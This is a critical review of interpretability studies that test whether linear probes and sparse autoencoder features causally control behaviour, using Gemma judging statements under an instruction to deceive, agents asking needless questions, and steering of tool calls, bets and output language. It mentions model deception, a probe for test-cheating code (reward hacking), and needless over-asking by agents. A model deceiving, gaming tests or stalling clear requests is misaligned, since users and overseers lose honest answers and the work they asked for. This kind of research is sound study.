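The number c_i measures how well feature i fits the probe's direction. It is the same for every text, while the feature's strength, f_i, changes from token to token. A feature with a c of 0.5 and a strength of 0.2 adds 0.1 to the probe's score, and a feature with a c of 0.1 and a strength of 30 adds 3. Tiwari and colleagues' main ranking uses the size of c_i and ignores f_i, so it would rank the first feature above the second, even though the second adds 30 times as much to the score.

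Feeding the probe's direction through the encoder is a more obvious method but a misleading one, as Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* When they encoded a steering vector from Gemma 2 2B, the top feature had a strength of 95. An all-zero vector gave the same feature a strength of 89, so the result mostly reflected the encoder's offset b_enc. Encoders also can't return negative strengths, so they can't show when a direction points away from a feature.

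Dot products avoid both problems, but they work poorly when features overlap. Mayne and colleagues describe two features with a cosine of −0.82, one of which was rarely active on their prompts. A probe pointing directly away from the active feature would have a c of 0.82 for the rarely active one.

### Two rankings that mostly disagree

The task comes from *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025). Gemma-2-9B is instructed to be deceptive and judge a statement such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" incorrectly, answering "True" or "False". Its accuracy would be zero if it always followed the instruction, but it followed it only part of the time. Long and colleagues found that accuracy on affirmative statements fell from 98% under a truthful instruction to 16% under the deceptive one, and accuracy on negated statements fell from 95%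 to 44%.

Tiwari and colleagues used 1,600 of these statements, all with the deceptive instruction, and recorded the layer 20 activation at the last token of each prompt. Long and colleagues' probes did best at layer 21, but Gemma Scope covers the assistant version of this model only at layers 9, 20 and 31.

The probe comes from a regression of the activations on two labels, whether the statement is true and whether it is negated. The truth part of the result, the direction w, separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98, even though the model had been told to lie. The researchers rejected an ordinary logistic classifier, which was at least 98% accurate on its training data, because its top features depended on an arbitrary setting, the penalty on large weights. When the penalty was strong, only about 4 of the top 30 features stayed the same. Two equally accurate probes can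 therefore use very different features.

The second ranking measures how sensitive Gemma's answer is to each feature. The margin

M = logit("True") − logit("False")

is positive when the model prefers "True". The researchers calculated the slope of M with respect to each feature's strength and averaged its absolute value over the statements.

The probe-fit and sensitivity rankings shared 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. Two unrelated rankings of 16,384 features would share about 200²/16,384 = 2.4 of their top 200, so the overlap is well above chance. Still, 178 of the probe's 200 best-fitting features were missing from the sensitivity list, and the rank correlation over all features was only 0.10.

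### What removing the features did

Ablation here subtracts a group's contribution from the activation:

h → h − Σ f_i d_i

where the sum covers the features in the group. (Other experiments clamp features to a chosen strength, as in one on whether an agent asks or acts.)

Shared features are those near the top of both lists. The probe-only group contains the features that best fit the probe, excluding any on the sensitivity list. A third group is random, and all three are the same size. Finding enough shared features required going well down both lists, since the top 256 of each had 23 features in common.

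Removing 16 shared features flipped 13.0% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 26.9%. Removing probe-only features flipped 6.1%, and removing random ones flipped 1.0%. Over five resamplings of the data, with 23 features per group, the averages were 10.5% for shared features, 5.9% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones.

The fairest comparison used half of the statements to compute the probe and both rankings, and the other half to test the ablations. Ablating 28 features per group flipped the model's answer on 12.2% of 800 statements for shared features (about 98 flips), 8.5% for probe-only features (about 68) and 1.0% for random features. The shared features still flipped more answers than the probe-only features, but by a factor of 1.4 instead of about 2.

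The 1% for random features is a weak baseline because most features have zero strength on any given token, so removing 16 at random usually removes almost nothing. A better control would be to remove random *active* features that account for as much of the activation as the features being tested.

The flip rate also doesn't rise steadily with the size of the group. It rose to 31% when the researchers removed 96 shared features, then fell to 10% when they removed all 126. They found that the lowest-ranked features moved the margin in the opposite direction and partly cancelled the effect of the others. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) points out that later layers can reinforce or suppress the effects of features, so a group's effect may not equal the sum of its members' effects. A low flip rate for a large group therefore doesn't show that its members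 have no influence.

Results also varied by topic. In a sample with 70 affirmative and 70 negated statements on each of six topics, removing 16 shared features flipped 8.1% of answers overall. For affirmative statements, it flipped 24% of answers about Spanish–English translations, 19% of those about inventors and none about animal classes. For negated statements, it flipped 14% of answers about animal classes and none about inventors.

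### The coherence check

Tiwari and colleagues checked whether their edits broke the model by measuring coherence, the share of outputs that were still either "True" or "False". They interpreted a flip rate only when coherence stayed high. It stayed at 100% for every group, so the check excluded no results.

This is easy to meet when the answers are one word long. In a test on 800 statements, Gemma originally answered "True" to 710. An edit that made it answer "False" to every statement would have had perfect coherence and a flip rate of 89%.

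Two other measurements suggest that serious damage to the model is less likely. Removing the shared features took away an average of only 5.7% of the activation's length and shifted the model's next-token probabilities by 0.11 nats, a modest change that includes the flips themselves. But the researchers didn't test whether the edited model could still do other tasks, such as answering ordinary questions, so we don't know how specific the edit is.

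### Why the flips don't restore honesty

On those 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, when it should have risen if the edit had made Gemma honest.

In the published totals, correct answers fell from 322 to 264, a net loss of 58. Since 86 answers changed to "False" and 4 changed to "True", between 70 and 74 of the 86 changes to "False" must have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. For most of the changed answers, then, Gemma had originally answered "True" to a true statement despite the instruction to deceive, and the edit made it answer "False".

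The researchers describe the effect as a fixed bias towards "False", but the edit flipped at least 22% of Gemma's correct "True" answers and at most 4% of its incorrect ones. Perhaps the shared features supply evidence that a statement is true, as the researchers suggest, and are mainly active on true statements. Or the instruction to lie may already have brought the correct answers close to flipping, so that a small push towards "False" was enough. Comparing the margins and feature strengths on true and false statements would help to decide between these explanations.

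The researchers also treat the consistent direction of the flips as a sign of causal control. The raw counts exaggerate this consistency, because Gemma had only 90 "False" answers that could flip to "True". The edit flipped 12.1% of "True" answers and 4.4% of "False" ones. If the statements were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time, so the edit probably does push answers towards "False". But the better evidence for control is that other groups of 16 features had much smaller effects.

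### Both rankings ignore feature strength

The study's most informative comparison uses a group of features chosen differently, with a trained mask that gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the mask to reproduce the probe's score from as few features as possible. It works with the full contributions f_i c_i, so it tends to select features that are both active and aligned with the probe. Its training used no information about Gemma's answers.

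| 16 features removed | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the mask | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| Shared | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Best fit with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The mask's features flipped the most answers, and only 3 of them were among the 16 with the best fit. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, only slightly more than the mask did. The probe therefore contained enough information to find influential features, and the mistake was ranking them by c_i alone. The paper's title, *Decodability is Not Causality*, suggests a broader failure, but its conclusion limits the claim to rankings that ignore activation.

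The mask's features had the largest effect on both the probe and behaviour, so the features that move the probe most do not always move behaviour least. That pattern does hold when we compare the best-fitting features with the shared ones.

The sensitivity ranking leaves out the same factor. For a small edit, removing feature i changes the margin by about

ΔM ≈ −f_i × (slope of M with respect to f_i)

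so a steep slope has no effect if the feature is inactive. Averaging absolute slopes also discards their signs, which lets features with opposite effects into the same group. This probably explains why the most sensitive features flipped so few answers.

It is less clear why the shared features did better than either list alone. Tiwari and colleagues say the shared features are both active and aligned, but neither ranking measures activity. The correlation between the sensitivity scores and average feature strength was only 0.07.

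In a follow-up study, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested the full product of slope and change in strength by removing single features from Gemma-2-9B. The product predicted the direction of the effect in 93% of cases, compared with 17% for a linear probe. The probe's score is below 50% because they counted a prediction of no effect as wrong. Their probe used only the last token, and many of the features were active only on earlier tokens.

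One example uses the text "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature ranked first by a statistical importance test barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403, even though that edit was a quarter of the size.

Guo and colleagues also prove a general limit on such rankings. Running a network on ordinary text shows how its output varies only along the combinations of activations that ordinary text produces. Two networks could agree on all of those combinations and still respond differently to an edit that moves the activations outside them, just as the two-number model responds differently to changes in each of its two perfectly correlated numbers. So without further assumptions, no statistic from unedited runs can determine what such an edit will do. Slopes can predict the effect if the edit is fairly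 small, because they are computed from the network itself. When Guo and colleagues steered with five times a feature's maximum strength, the slope's prediction was badly off in most cases.

### Selection and reconstruction error

Tiwari and colleagues selected the shared features partly for their effect on the output, and they excluded features on the sensitivity list from the probe-only group. Some of the difference in flip rates therefore comes from this selection, even on held-out statements. The mask's result doesn't have this problem, which is another reason to give it more weight than the headline comparison. A control group of features that are equally active and sensitive, but don't fit the probe, would show what the probe adds.

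Another concern is how much the autoencoder leaves out. Its reconstructions had an average cosine of 0.89 with the real activations and a normalised squared error of 0.21. We can't tell from these averages whether the autoencoder keeps the truth signal. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) proved that two reconstructions with equal error and sparsity can preserve different linear readouts.

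Tiwari and colleagues had this problem with a second probe, in Qwen3-8B, that detects code written to cheat on visible tests. Reconstruction preserved only 26% of that probe's score. Removing its best-fitting features flipped about a third of its predictions on reconstructed activations but almost none on the real ones. The problem probably affects the truth probe less, since removing just 16 of its features changed the score on real activations by 40%.

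All of the behavioural results come from one model at one layer. Removing the whole direction there left more than four-fifths of the answers unchanged, so the direction affects some answers, but most don't depend on it.

### A causal answer that the model doesn't give

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reports a larger gap between what a probe can find and what a model answers. It uses CLadder, a benchmark of short stories followed by yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. In 80 of the items, the story contradicts common sense, for example by stating that smoking prevents lung cancer. Each question has a partner that swaps cause and effect, asking whether e causes c instead of whether c causes e.

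Ding and Zhang trained a linear probe only on stories that agree with common sense, then applied it to stories that do not. In models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probe recovered the answer supported by the story at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the right answer but fall back on common sense when they have to say "Yes" or "No".

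The accuracy figures don't fit that explanation well. A model that always fell back on common sense should be wrong on nearly all of these stories, not half of them. And Qwen2.5-7B, the most closely studied model, was only 53.7% accurate on the stories that agree with common sense, so it seems to answer this type of question badly whatever the story says.

The probe's 97% success rate is also less impressive than it looks because, as Ding and Zhang acknowledge, the format of the question partly gives away the label. When they trained a probe on one wording and tested it on another, accuracy averaged 67% and was sometimes no better than guessing. In one test on new kinds of stories, the probe was right 8% of the time, while the model answered every question correctly.

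Changing the form of the answer gave better evidence that the models have the information. Qwen2.5-7B was right 98.8% of the time when it had to choose between "c causes e" and "e causes c", but only 26.3% of the time on a plain yes-or-no question in the same experiment. The correct option appears to have always been A, so a preference for A could have helped. Such a preference can't fully explain the result, though, because the model chose A only 38% of the time in another version where A stood for "Yes".

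### Removing and swapping the causal coordinate

To test whether Qwen uses the information, Ding and Zhang edited its last layer along the direction in which the activations for paired questions differ most. They didn't edit the probe's direction, which worked best at layer 8.

Removing the direction made the model's next-token predictions for the two questions in a pair almost identical. The difference between them, measured on 30 pairs, shrank by 96%. Removing a direction computed from nonsense stories shrank it by 32%, and removing a random direction had no real effect.

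This shows that the predictions differ mainly because of that direction, but it is weak evidence that the direction represents causality. Only the output step comes after the last layer, so removing the biggest difference between two activations there should make the outputs similar, whatever the difference represents. A method designed to erase everything a linear probe could use to read the label reduced the difference by only 22%, so removing the direction may have removed much besides information about the label.

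For the swap, Ding and Zhang set the coordinate on stories that contradict common sense to its average value on stories that agree with common sense. The number of correct answers went from 40 to 41 out of 80. The same edit along the nonsense direction also gave 41. Raising the coordinate to two standard deviations above that average changed at least three answers, and the number of correct ones fell to 39. Ding and Zhang describe this as a null result with limited power, because 80 questions are too few to detect a shift of less than about ten percentage points.

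The swap was also small, moving the average coordinate from 24.1 to 26.3, about half a standard deviation. In the paper's description of its method, the new value comes from the paired question, which would reverse cause and effect, but the published results use group averages. Swapping the values within each pair would be a much better test of whether this coordinate controls the answer.

Replacing the entire last-layer activation had a bigger effect. Ding and Zhang took 42 questions that Qwen had answered incorrectly and replaced the activation for each with one from a question it had answered correctly. This corrected 24 of the 42 answers, compared with 13 when the activation came from a random question. The model computes its next word from this activation alone, so the edit makes it repeat the other question's answer. The 24 corrected questions were those that had the same correct answer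 as the question supplying the activation. Ding and Zhang instead interpret the result as evidence that the full activation is sufficient to correct the answer.

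## One coordinate that decides whether an agent asks or acts

The truth direction in Gemma and the causal direction in Qwen changed only a minority of answers. Editing a single coordinate had a much larger effect in *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026), where it turned 72% to 100% of small agents' needless questions into direct actions across five open models. However, the edits pushed the coordinate well beyond its usual values, and the study did not test a random push of the same size.

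### The same instruction with different items

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by issuing commands. Each task in this study gives the agent a one-line instruction and a workspace with three items. The agent replies either with ACTION and an item, or with ASK and a question. The tasks come in pairs that share an instruction and differ only in the items shown. For instance, an instruction to open the report would be clear if the workspace held one report, and ambiguous if it held two. An agent over-asks when it asks a question even though the request is clear. An automatic rule labels each reply.

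The pairing prevents a probe from using the wording of the instruction to tell clear requests from ambiguous ones. It doesn't remove every cue, because the items still differ.

To find what separates asking from acting, the researchers needed models that sometimes ask and sometimes act on clear requests. Only 5 of the 13 they tried qualified. Of the other eight, three asked about every clear request, two almost never asked even about ambiguous ones, and three didn't follow the reply format. Four of the five qualifying models asked needlessly about 84% to 90% of clear requests, and Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, about 36%. The results therefore apply to models with mixed behaviour, which seem to be uncommon among small models on this task.

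Zavattari and colleagues first meant to study a different failure, in which an agent asked a reasonable question, received the answer and then asked again. This happened in 45% to 67% of episodes. In both models they checked, it stopped completely once the prompt included the agent's own earlier question. A probe might well have predicted the repeated questions, even though they happened because the prompt left out the earlier one.

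### Two probes and a text-only baseline

The researchers trained two linear probes at each layer. The decision probe predicts whether the agent is about to ask or act, and the belief probe predicts whether the request is ambiguous. In all five models, the decision probe reached an AUC of at least 0.997 in a middle or late layer. The belief probe was no better than guessing at the first layer, improved sharply in the middle layers and peaked at an earlier layer than the decision probe.

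These scores prove little, as Zavattari and colleagues acknowledge, because a baseline that used only the prompt's content reached 0.93 to 0.99 on Qwen. The agents always chose the most probable next token, so the prompt determined the reply. The probe could therefore succeed by detecting a cue in the prompt, as the Pythia probes may have done. The decision probe was already well above chance at the first layer, which is too early for the model to have computed a decision.

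Comparing a probe with a text-only predictor can substantially change the conclusion. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained probes on four models while the models wrote stories, to predict whether coming events would change a character, a relationship or the wider world. The probes beat a constant guess for at least the next four events. But their advantage over predictors trained on embeddings of the same text was reliable only for the next event, so their longer-range success may reflect what any reader could infer from the story so far.

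### Choosing the layer and dose before the test

The causal test sets the coordinate along the decision probe's direction to a chosen value c. Let m_ask be the average coordinate in training episodes where the agent over-asked, and m_act the average where it acted. The study uses two doses:

milder dose: c = m_act

larger dose: c = m_act + (m_act − m_ask)

If the averages were −4 for asking and 4 for acting, the milder dose would set the coordinate to 4 and the larger one to 12. In an average over-asking episode, the coordinate would therefore move by 8 or 16. An edit counts as a flip if the first token of ACTION ends up with a higher logit than the first token of ASK.

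For each model, Zavattari and colleagues picked the layer and dose that flipped the most over-asks in the training episodes, then tested that choice once on held-out ones. They had originally compared layers on the test episodes, but changed the procedure after an outside audit by a language model. In four models, both methods picked the same layer. In OLMo-3, the layer chosen on training data flipped 72% of over-asks, compared with 80% for the best layer on the test data, so the old method would have given a result eight percentage points higher.

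Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied the same principle to seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj chose the layer on validation data, then chose the strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering the score on any of three standard benchmarks by more than a set limit. Raj fixed both choices before testing on new data, where the effects on behaviour held up very well, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between validation and test.

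The limits on side effects held up less well on new data. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen edits both changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. With a limit of three points, 72.7% did. A steering test can therefore estimate the main effect correctly but underestimate the side effects, unless the researcher also measures them on new examples.

### Flip rates in five models

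| Model | Layer (depth) | Larger dose | Milder dose | Random direction, milder dose | Over-asks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28 (78%) | 97% | 20% | 0% | 74 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21 (81%) | 83% | 12% | 0% | 76 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 21 (66%) | 72% | 20% | 0% | 79 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 22 (55%) | 95% | 16% | 0% | 81 |
| Phi-4 | 22 (55%) | 100% | 75% | 0% | 24 |

The effect depends heavily on the layer. In Qwen, the edit flipped 97% of over-asks at layer 28, 23% at layer 24 and none at layers 12 or 20. In Phi-4, it flipped all of them at every tested layer from 22 to 34. In all five models, the decision was readable several layers before the edit began to work. Xun found a similar gap over the course of training, with probes succeeding long before steering does.

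A higher logit for ACTION doesn't guarantee a sensible reply, so the researchers also let some edited models write out their answers. In Qwen, 97% of over-asks still flipped, 99% of replies had the right format and 95% acted on the correct item. Gemma acted on the correct item in all 65 episodes that flipped in this check. These replies are much better evidence of coherence than the one-word answers in the truth-probe study, because the model had to use the instruction and the workspace to pick the item.

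The milder dose sets the coordinate to its average value in episodes where the agent acted, yet in four models 80% to 88% of over-asks remained over-asks. Something else in the activations must also separate the two kinds of episode, and the larger dose apparently works by overwhelming it. The title of this section therefore slightly overstates the coordinate's role, because within its normal range the coordinate changes a minority of decisions in most of these models.

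Zavattari and colleagues also never edited this coordinate to turn an action into a question, so they showed that editing it can stop over-asking, but not that editing it can cause over-asking.

### The missing random control

In all five models, the random directions flipped no over-asks at the chosen layer and at most 1 of 74 at any layer. But the researchers tested them only with the milder recipe, which sets the coordinate to the acting average. Along a random direction, the asking and acting averages are almost the same, so this edit barely moves the activation. The control shows that the editing procedure doesn't cause flips by itself, but not whether an equally hard push in an arbitrary direction would.

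Steering a model along a random direction can also change its behaviour. Jung and colleagues steered OLMo-3.1-32B towards or away from events that change relationships, and tested a random direction of equal length for comparison. At the two highest strengths, the random direction lowered the share of these events by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. The probe's direction raised the share by 17 and 26 points when steering towards them and lowered it by 24 and 33 points when steering away.

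Damage to the model is unlikely to explain the flips in the ask-or-act study, since the edited models still chose the right item. But the choice between asking and acting may be so finely balanced that many different large edits would each tip it towards acting and leave the rest of the model's behaviour intact. The milder dose is only weak evidence against this. It flipped the fewest episodes in Gemma, and even there the difference between its 9 flips and the comparison edit's 0 is very unlikely to be chance, but the two edits differed in size.

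Raj's controls would resolve most of this uncertainty. They include random directions of the same length as the tested one, directions computed after shuffling the labels, and directions matched for how much they disturb the model's output on unrelated text. The learned directions clearly outperformed all three. Zavattari and colleagues didn't record how far each of their edits moved the activation, so readers can't make the comparison from the published results.

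### A readable belief with little visible effect

In four of the five models, over-asking does not seem to result from the agent representing a clear request as ambiguous. The belief probe gives each episode a score that is positive for "ambiguous" and negative for "unambiguous". In Qwen, the average was −2.22 when the agent over-asked and −2.65 when it acted. In the other three of these models, requests that led to over-asking also scored nearly as clear as the ones the agent acted on.

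Zavattari and colleagues edited the belief coordinate in Qwen and Gemma to test whether it affects the decision to ask or act. Pushing it towards "unambiguous" removed at most 1 of 74 over-asks in Qwen and none of 76 in Gemma. Pushing it towards "ambiguous" in episodes where the agent had acted led to a question in 0 of 13 episodes in Qwen and 1 of 12 in Gemma. The belief and decision directions were also nearly perpendicular in every model tested. The researchers conclude that these models correctly represent the request as clear but don't use that information when deciding.

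The larger of these two tests is less informative because the over-asked episodes were already on the "unambiguous" side, so the edit pushed the model towards something it already represented. The push towards "ambiguous" does reverse what the model represents, but the samples were very small. The 95% intervals include true flip rates of up to 23% in Qwen and 35% in Gemma. The decision direction flipped only 20% and 12% at the milder dose, so the test could easily have missed an effect of that size.

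A probe's direction may also differ from the one that later layers use, as in the two-number model, where some perfect probes pointed the wrong way for steering. The result is good evidence that this particular direction has little effect in Qwen and Gemma, but weaker evidence that the models don't use information about whether a request is ambiguous. Removing every direction that carries that information, as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT, would test this better.

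Phi-4's average belief score, by contrast, was −12 for over-asked requests and −41 for those it acted on, so it over-asked mainly when the score indicated a less clear request. That would fit with the 75% flip rate at the milder dose, since close decisions should need a smaller dose to reverse. But this is one model with 24 test episodes, and the researchers didn't report editing its belief coordinate in both directions.

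### Needing a tool and calling one

A similar gap appears in models that can call a calculator or a search engine. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) counted a tool as necessary for a question if the model got it wrong at least once in ten attempts without one. By this standard, four models made the wrong choice about calling a tool on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems. Probes could often read both whether a tool was necessary and whether the model would call one, but the two directions were nearly perpendicular in the late layers at the last token.

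Steering along the call direction corrected 66% to 100% of the wrong choices in two models. Cheng and colleagues tried several steering strengths and reported no random control, so these rates have the same weakness as the larger dose in the ask-or-act study. They did not steer along the need direction because, they argue, no output directly reveals what a model believes. An experimenter can still check whether editing the belief changes the action, as Zavattari and colleagues did with their belief edits.

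Cheng and colleagues describe their result as a gap between knowing and doing. "Knowing" may be too strong, because the need for a calculator is partly visible in the length and form of the problem, and a probe can combine cues that the model never combines. When they asked the models whether a tool was necessary, the answers had a correlation of only 0.07 to 0.23 with the actual need on arithmetic.

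Other studies have changed behaviour with directions for ambiguity. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) subtracted Qwen3-4B's average activations for clear questions from those for ambiguous ones. The questions came in closely matched pairs, such as one about when the film *Casino Royale* came out, with and without the film's year. Adding the resulting direction in the middle layers made the model decline to answer or ask for details more often, while random vectors had no effect. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) got a similar shift by editing a few neurons.

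These results are compatible with the belief being inert in Qwen2.5 and Gemma. If a model tends to answer clear questions and hold back on ambiguous ones, the difference between its activations on the two groups reflects both the ambiguity and the model's upcoming decision. Zhang and colleagues mixed the two by comparing clear questions with ambiguous ones on which the model had abstained. Most of the ask-or-act models ask about nearly everything, clear or not, so a probe for ambiguity picks up much less of the decision.

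### Using the belief as a trigger

A direction that has no effect when edited can still be useful to read. Zavattari and colleagues built a gate that edits the decision coordinate only when the belief probe indicates that the request is clear and the decision probe indicates that the agent is about to ask a question. In three runs with Qwen, each on 200 new scenarios, the gate reduced total failures from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. It removed only two to four of about 93 legitimate questions per run, but in those cases the agent acted on a request it should have queried.

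The researchers also retrained each model to ask fewer needless questions, changing either all layers or only the layers where the edit had worked. Changing only those layers did better in Qwen, while changing all layers did better in Gemma and OLMo-3, and mostly in Nemo. In Phi-4, the restricted version passed in one run of three. Two rules the researchers wrote beforehand failed to predict which version would do better.

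### A style direction that works better in Gemma

One control is a direction for reply style. The researchers gave the model the same clear requests with an instruction either to always ask or to never ask, then took the difference between the two average activations. Because the requests are the same, this direction separates asking from acting without any difference in ambiguity.

At the milder dose in Qwen, the more general direction, which switches between two kinds of reply, flipped 5 of 74 over-asks, while the decision probe's direction flipped 15. In Gemma, the general direction flipped 76 of 76 and the decision direction flipped 9. The two directions have a cosine of about 0.5 in Gemma and are nearly perpendicular in Qwen. So the decision direction isn't the most effective one in Gemma, and it may work there largely because it overlaps with the general direction.

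Without measurements of edit size, we also can't tell how much better the style direction is for a push of equal size. Telling the model to always or never ask may separate the average activations much further than the model's own choices do, and the same recipe would then push harder along the style direction.

Zavattari and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder to see whether they could separate the decision from the style. Ten features read the coming decision about as well as the full probe did. But of the 50 features most closely tied to the decision and the 50 most closely tied to style, 19 were the same, when chance would give about 0.15. They then clamped groups of features, fixing their strengths at the milder dose, in 78 over-asks:

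| Features clamped | Over-asks flipped | Shift along the style direction |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 0 | not given |
| Style only | 0 | −2.1 |
| Shared by both | 4 | −6.5 |
| Ten best at reading the decision | 7 | −12.9 |

The ten best readers flipped 9% of over-asks, close to the 12% from the full decision direction at the same dose. The difference from zero is probably real (p = 0.014), although this was one of several groups and the researchers added it after the audit. The difference between 7 and 4 could easily be chance. The groups that flipped any over-asks also moved the style coordinate furthest, which fits the idea that the decision direction works through style in this model.

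Random features again make a poor control, because the ones chosen were inactive in these episodes and clamping them changed nothing. A person choosing features by their automatic descriptions could easily have picked the wrong ones. The features that flipped nothing include "user choices" and "unclear or undetermined", which sound like what a model would need to decide whether to ask. The descriptions of the shared features relate to questions, the word ACTION, and certainty or doubt.

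### Blind checks of the labels

Every flip rate here depends on labels from an automatic rule, so Zavattari and colleagues had two people check samples of 60 episodes. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of episodes on which two judges agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

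The first author and an independent annotator both labelled a sample of 60 episodes. The annotator saw neither the correct answers nor any identifiers that could reveal them. Kappa was 0.90 between the annotator and the rule, 0.93 between the first author and the rule, and 0.97 between the annotator and the first author. If about half the episodes called for a correction, these values correspond to three, two and one disagreements. The annotator's result deserves the most weight because the first author's episode names accidentally contained the answer, though the author reports not having noticed.

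A second check mixed episodes from before and after steering and hid which was which. The need for correction fell by 81% according to the independent annotator and by 87% according to the automatic judge on the same sample. Agreement was 0.79 before the annotator corrected three typing errors and 0.92 after. Hiding the condition avoids the main problem with the *ATLAS* labels, where the reviewer could see which condition each answer came from. Whether a request is clear is also easier to judge than whether a political answer is acceptable, because it follows from the items on display and takes less interpretation.

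### Paper losses and realized losses

Gambling provides another case of a variable that is easy to read but hard to steer with. A gambler's loss is a paper loss until they settle up, when it becomes a realized loss. People tend to take more risk after a paper loss and less after a realized one, a pattern known as the realization effect. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) asked whether language models do the same and whether they internally represent the difference between the two kinds of loss.

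The first test pooled replies from 25 models, which chose a bet from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. The models' choices depended on how the prompt described earlier results, but not in the way people's do. Larger realized losses led to larger bets, whereas the human pattern is to bet less.

Walsh and Barkett then computed a difference-of-means direction at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, using 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether an outcome was open or settled. The settled version had the higher coordinate along this direction in 91% of new pairs of the same kind, 81% of 324 pairs about betting and investing, and 26 of 28 pairs written by another language model.

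Steering along this direction had very little effect. The average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs at every positive strength, but it also rose by 12 francs when the steering was reversed. The median change was zero at every strength, and the average risk level never moved by more than 0.1. About a quarter of the 648 prompts dropped out of each comparison, mostly because the replies didn't contain two usable numbers. There was no random control, and the paper gives no intervals for the steering effects.

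Unedited replies gave similar results. A higher coordinate went with larger bets, but the link disappeared when Walsh and Barkett controlled for prompt type. Within matched pairs, the difference in coordinate correlated at 0.07 with the difference in bets and at 0.001 with the difference in risk level. Gemma's choices may hardly depend on whether a loss is settled, in which case even a perfect edit of this variable shouldn't change them.

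To check whether the direction could affect anything at all, the researchers asked Gemma to label each scenario as "paper" or "realized". Steering one way raised the share it labelled realized from 14% to 20%, and steering the other way lowered it to 12%. Both changes were as expected, but Gemma was barely better than guessing with or without steering, and some prompts repeated the instructions by mistake.

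Weak steering could still explain Walsh and Barkett's null result. They argue that it can't, because pushing the other way should then at least have reversed the effect, but a push that is too small will do nothing in either direction. On the betting and investing prompts, the average gap between settled and open versions was 137. If the paper measures its steering strengths on the same scale, the only negative push, −50, covered about a third of that gap, and the strongest positive one, 150, barely exceeded it. Most of the ask-or-act models also kept asking when the edit covered only the natural gap between the two classes, and changed their decision when it covered twice that.

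## Directions that change behaviour without being necessary or specific

An edit along a direction can change a model's behaviour even when the direction is neither necessary for that behaviour nor specific to it. Joshi and colleagues describe a vector as a control handle if it reliably steers a model. Showing that the model itself uses the direction as a variable takes further evidence, such as success on new kinds of input.

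### A direction for the output language

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, looked for directions that set the language a model writes in. For each pair of languages, Srivastav ran at least 10,000 translated sentence pairs through a model and recorded the activation at each sentence's last token. A principal component analysis at each layer gave the 150 perpendicular directions along which these activations varied most. Srivastav kept the one that best separated the two languages, relative to the spread within each. The steering edit is

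h → h + αΔd

where Δ is the average gap between the two languages' coordinates. With α = 1, the edit moves a typical English activation to the Chinese average.

Adding the direction strongly changes the output language. In Qwen 3.5-2B, a push at layer 18 with α = 5 made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random push of the same length. Pushing the opposite way cut the Chinese share from 89.0% to 0.1%, while the random push left it at 86.6%. These random pushes matched the size of the edit, unlike the controls in the ask-or-act study. Some smaller edits also worked. For example, moving Spanish activations to the Chinese average at layer 20 switched the output completely.

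The best layers varied with the model, the languages and the direction of the switch. In the same 24-layer Qwen model, switching from English to Chinese worked best in layers 17 to 23, while switching to Spanish worked in two bands, layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21. Steering towards English was always easier than steering away from it. In Qwen 3.5-9B, 82.5% of outputs steered from Chinese to English switched language without becoming repetitive, compared with 6.6% from English to Chinese.

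### Why removing it does not erase the language

To test whether the model needs the direction, Srivastav set the coordinate to its average over both languages while Qwen was writing Chinese. In the early and middle layers, this left the Chinese share close to 89%. It had a strong effect only at layer 24, the last layer, where it lowered the share to 17.6%.

Later layers may restore what the edit removes, since they can recover the language from the rest of the prompt. This would explain why removal worked at the last layer, where no later layer could undo it. Even there, the result doesn't show that the direction is necessary for Chinese output. Srivastav interprets the result as a fallback to English, which fits how easily these models switch to English. In some larger Qwen models, even random pushes moved Chinese output noticeably towards English.

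If several directions carry the same information, removing one of them understates its role. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which studies a model's personas with sparse autoencoders, gives this as a reason to prefer steering to ablation. However, steering can't show whether a feature is necessary.

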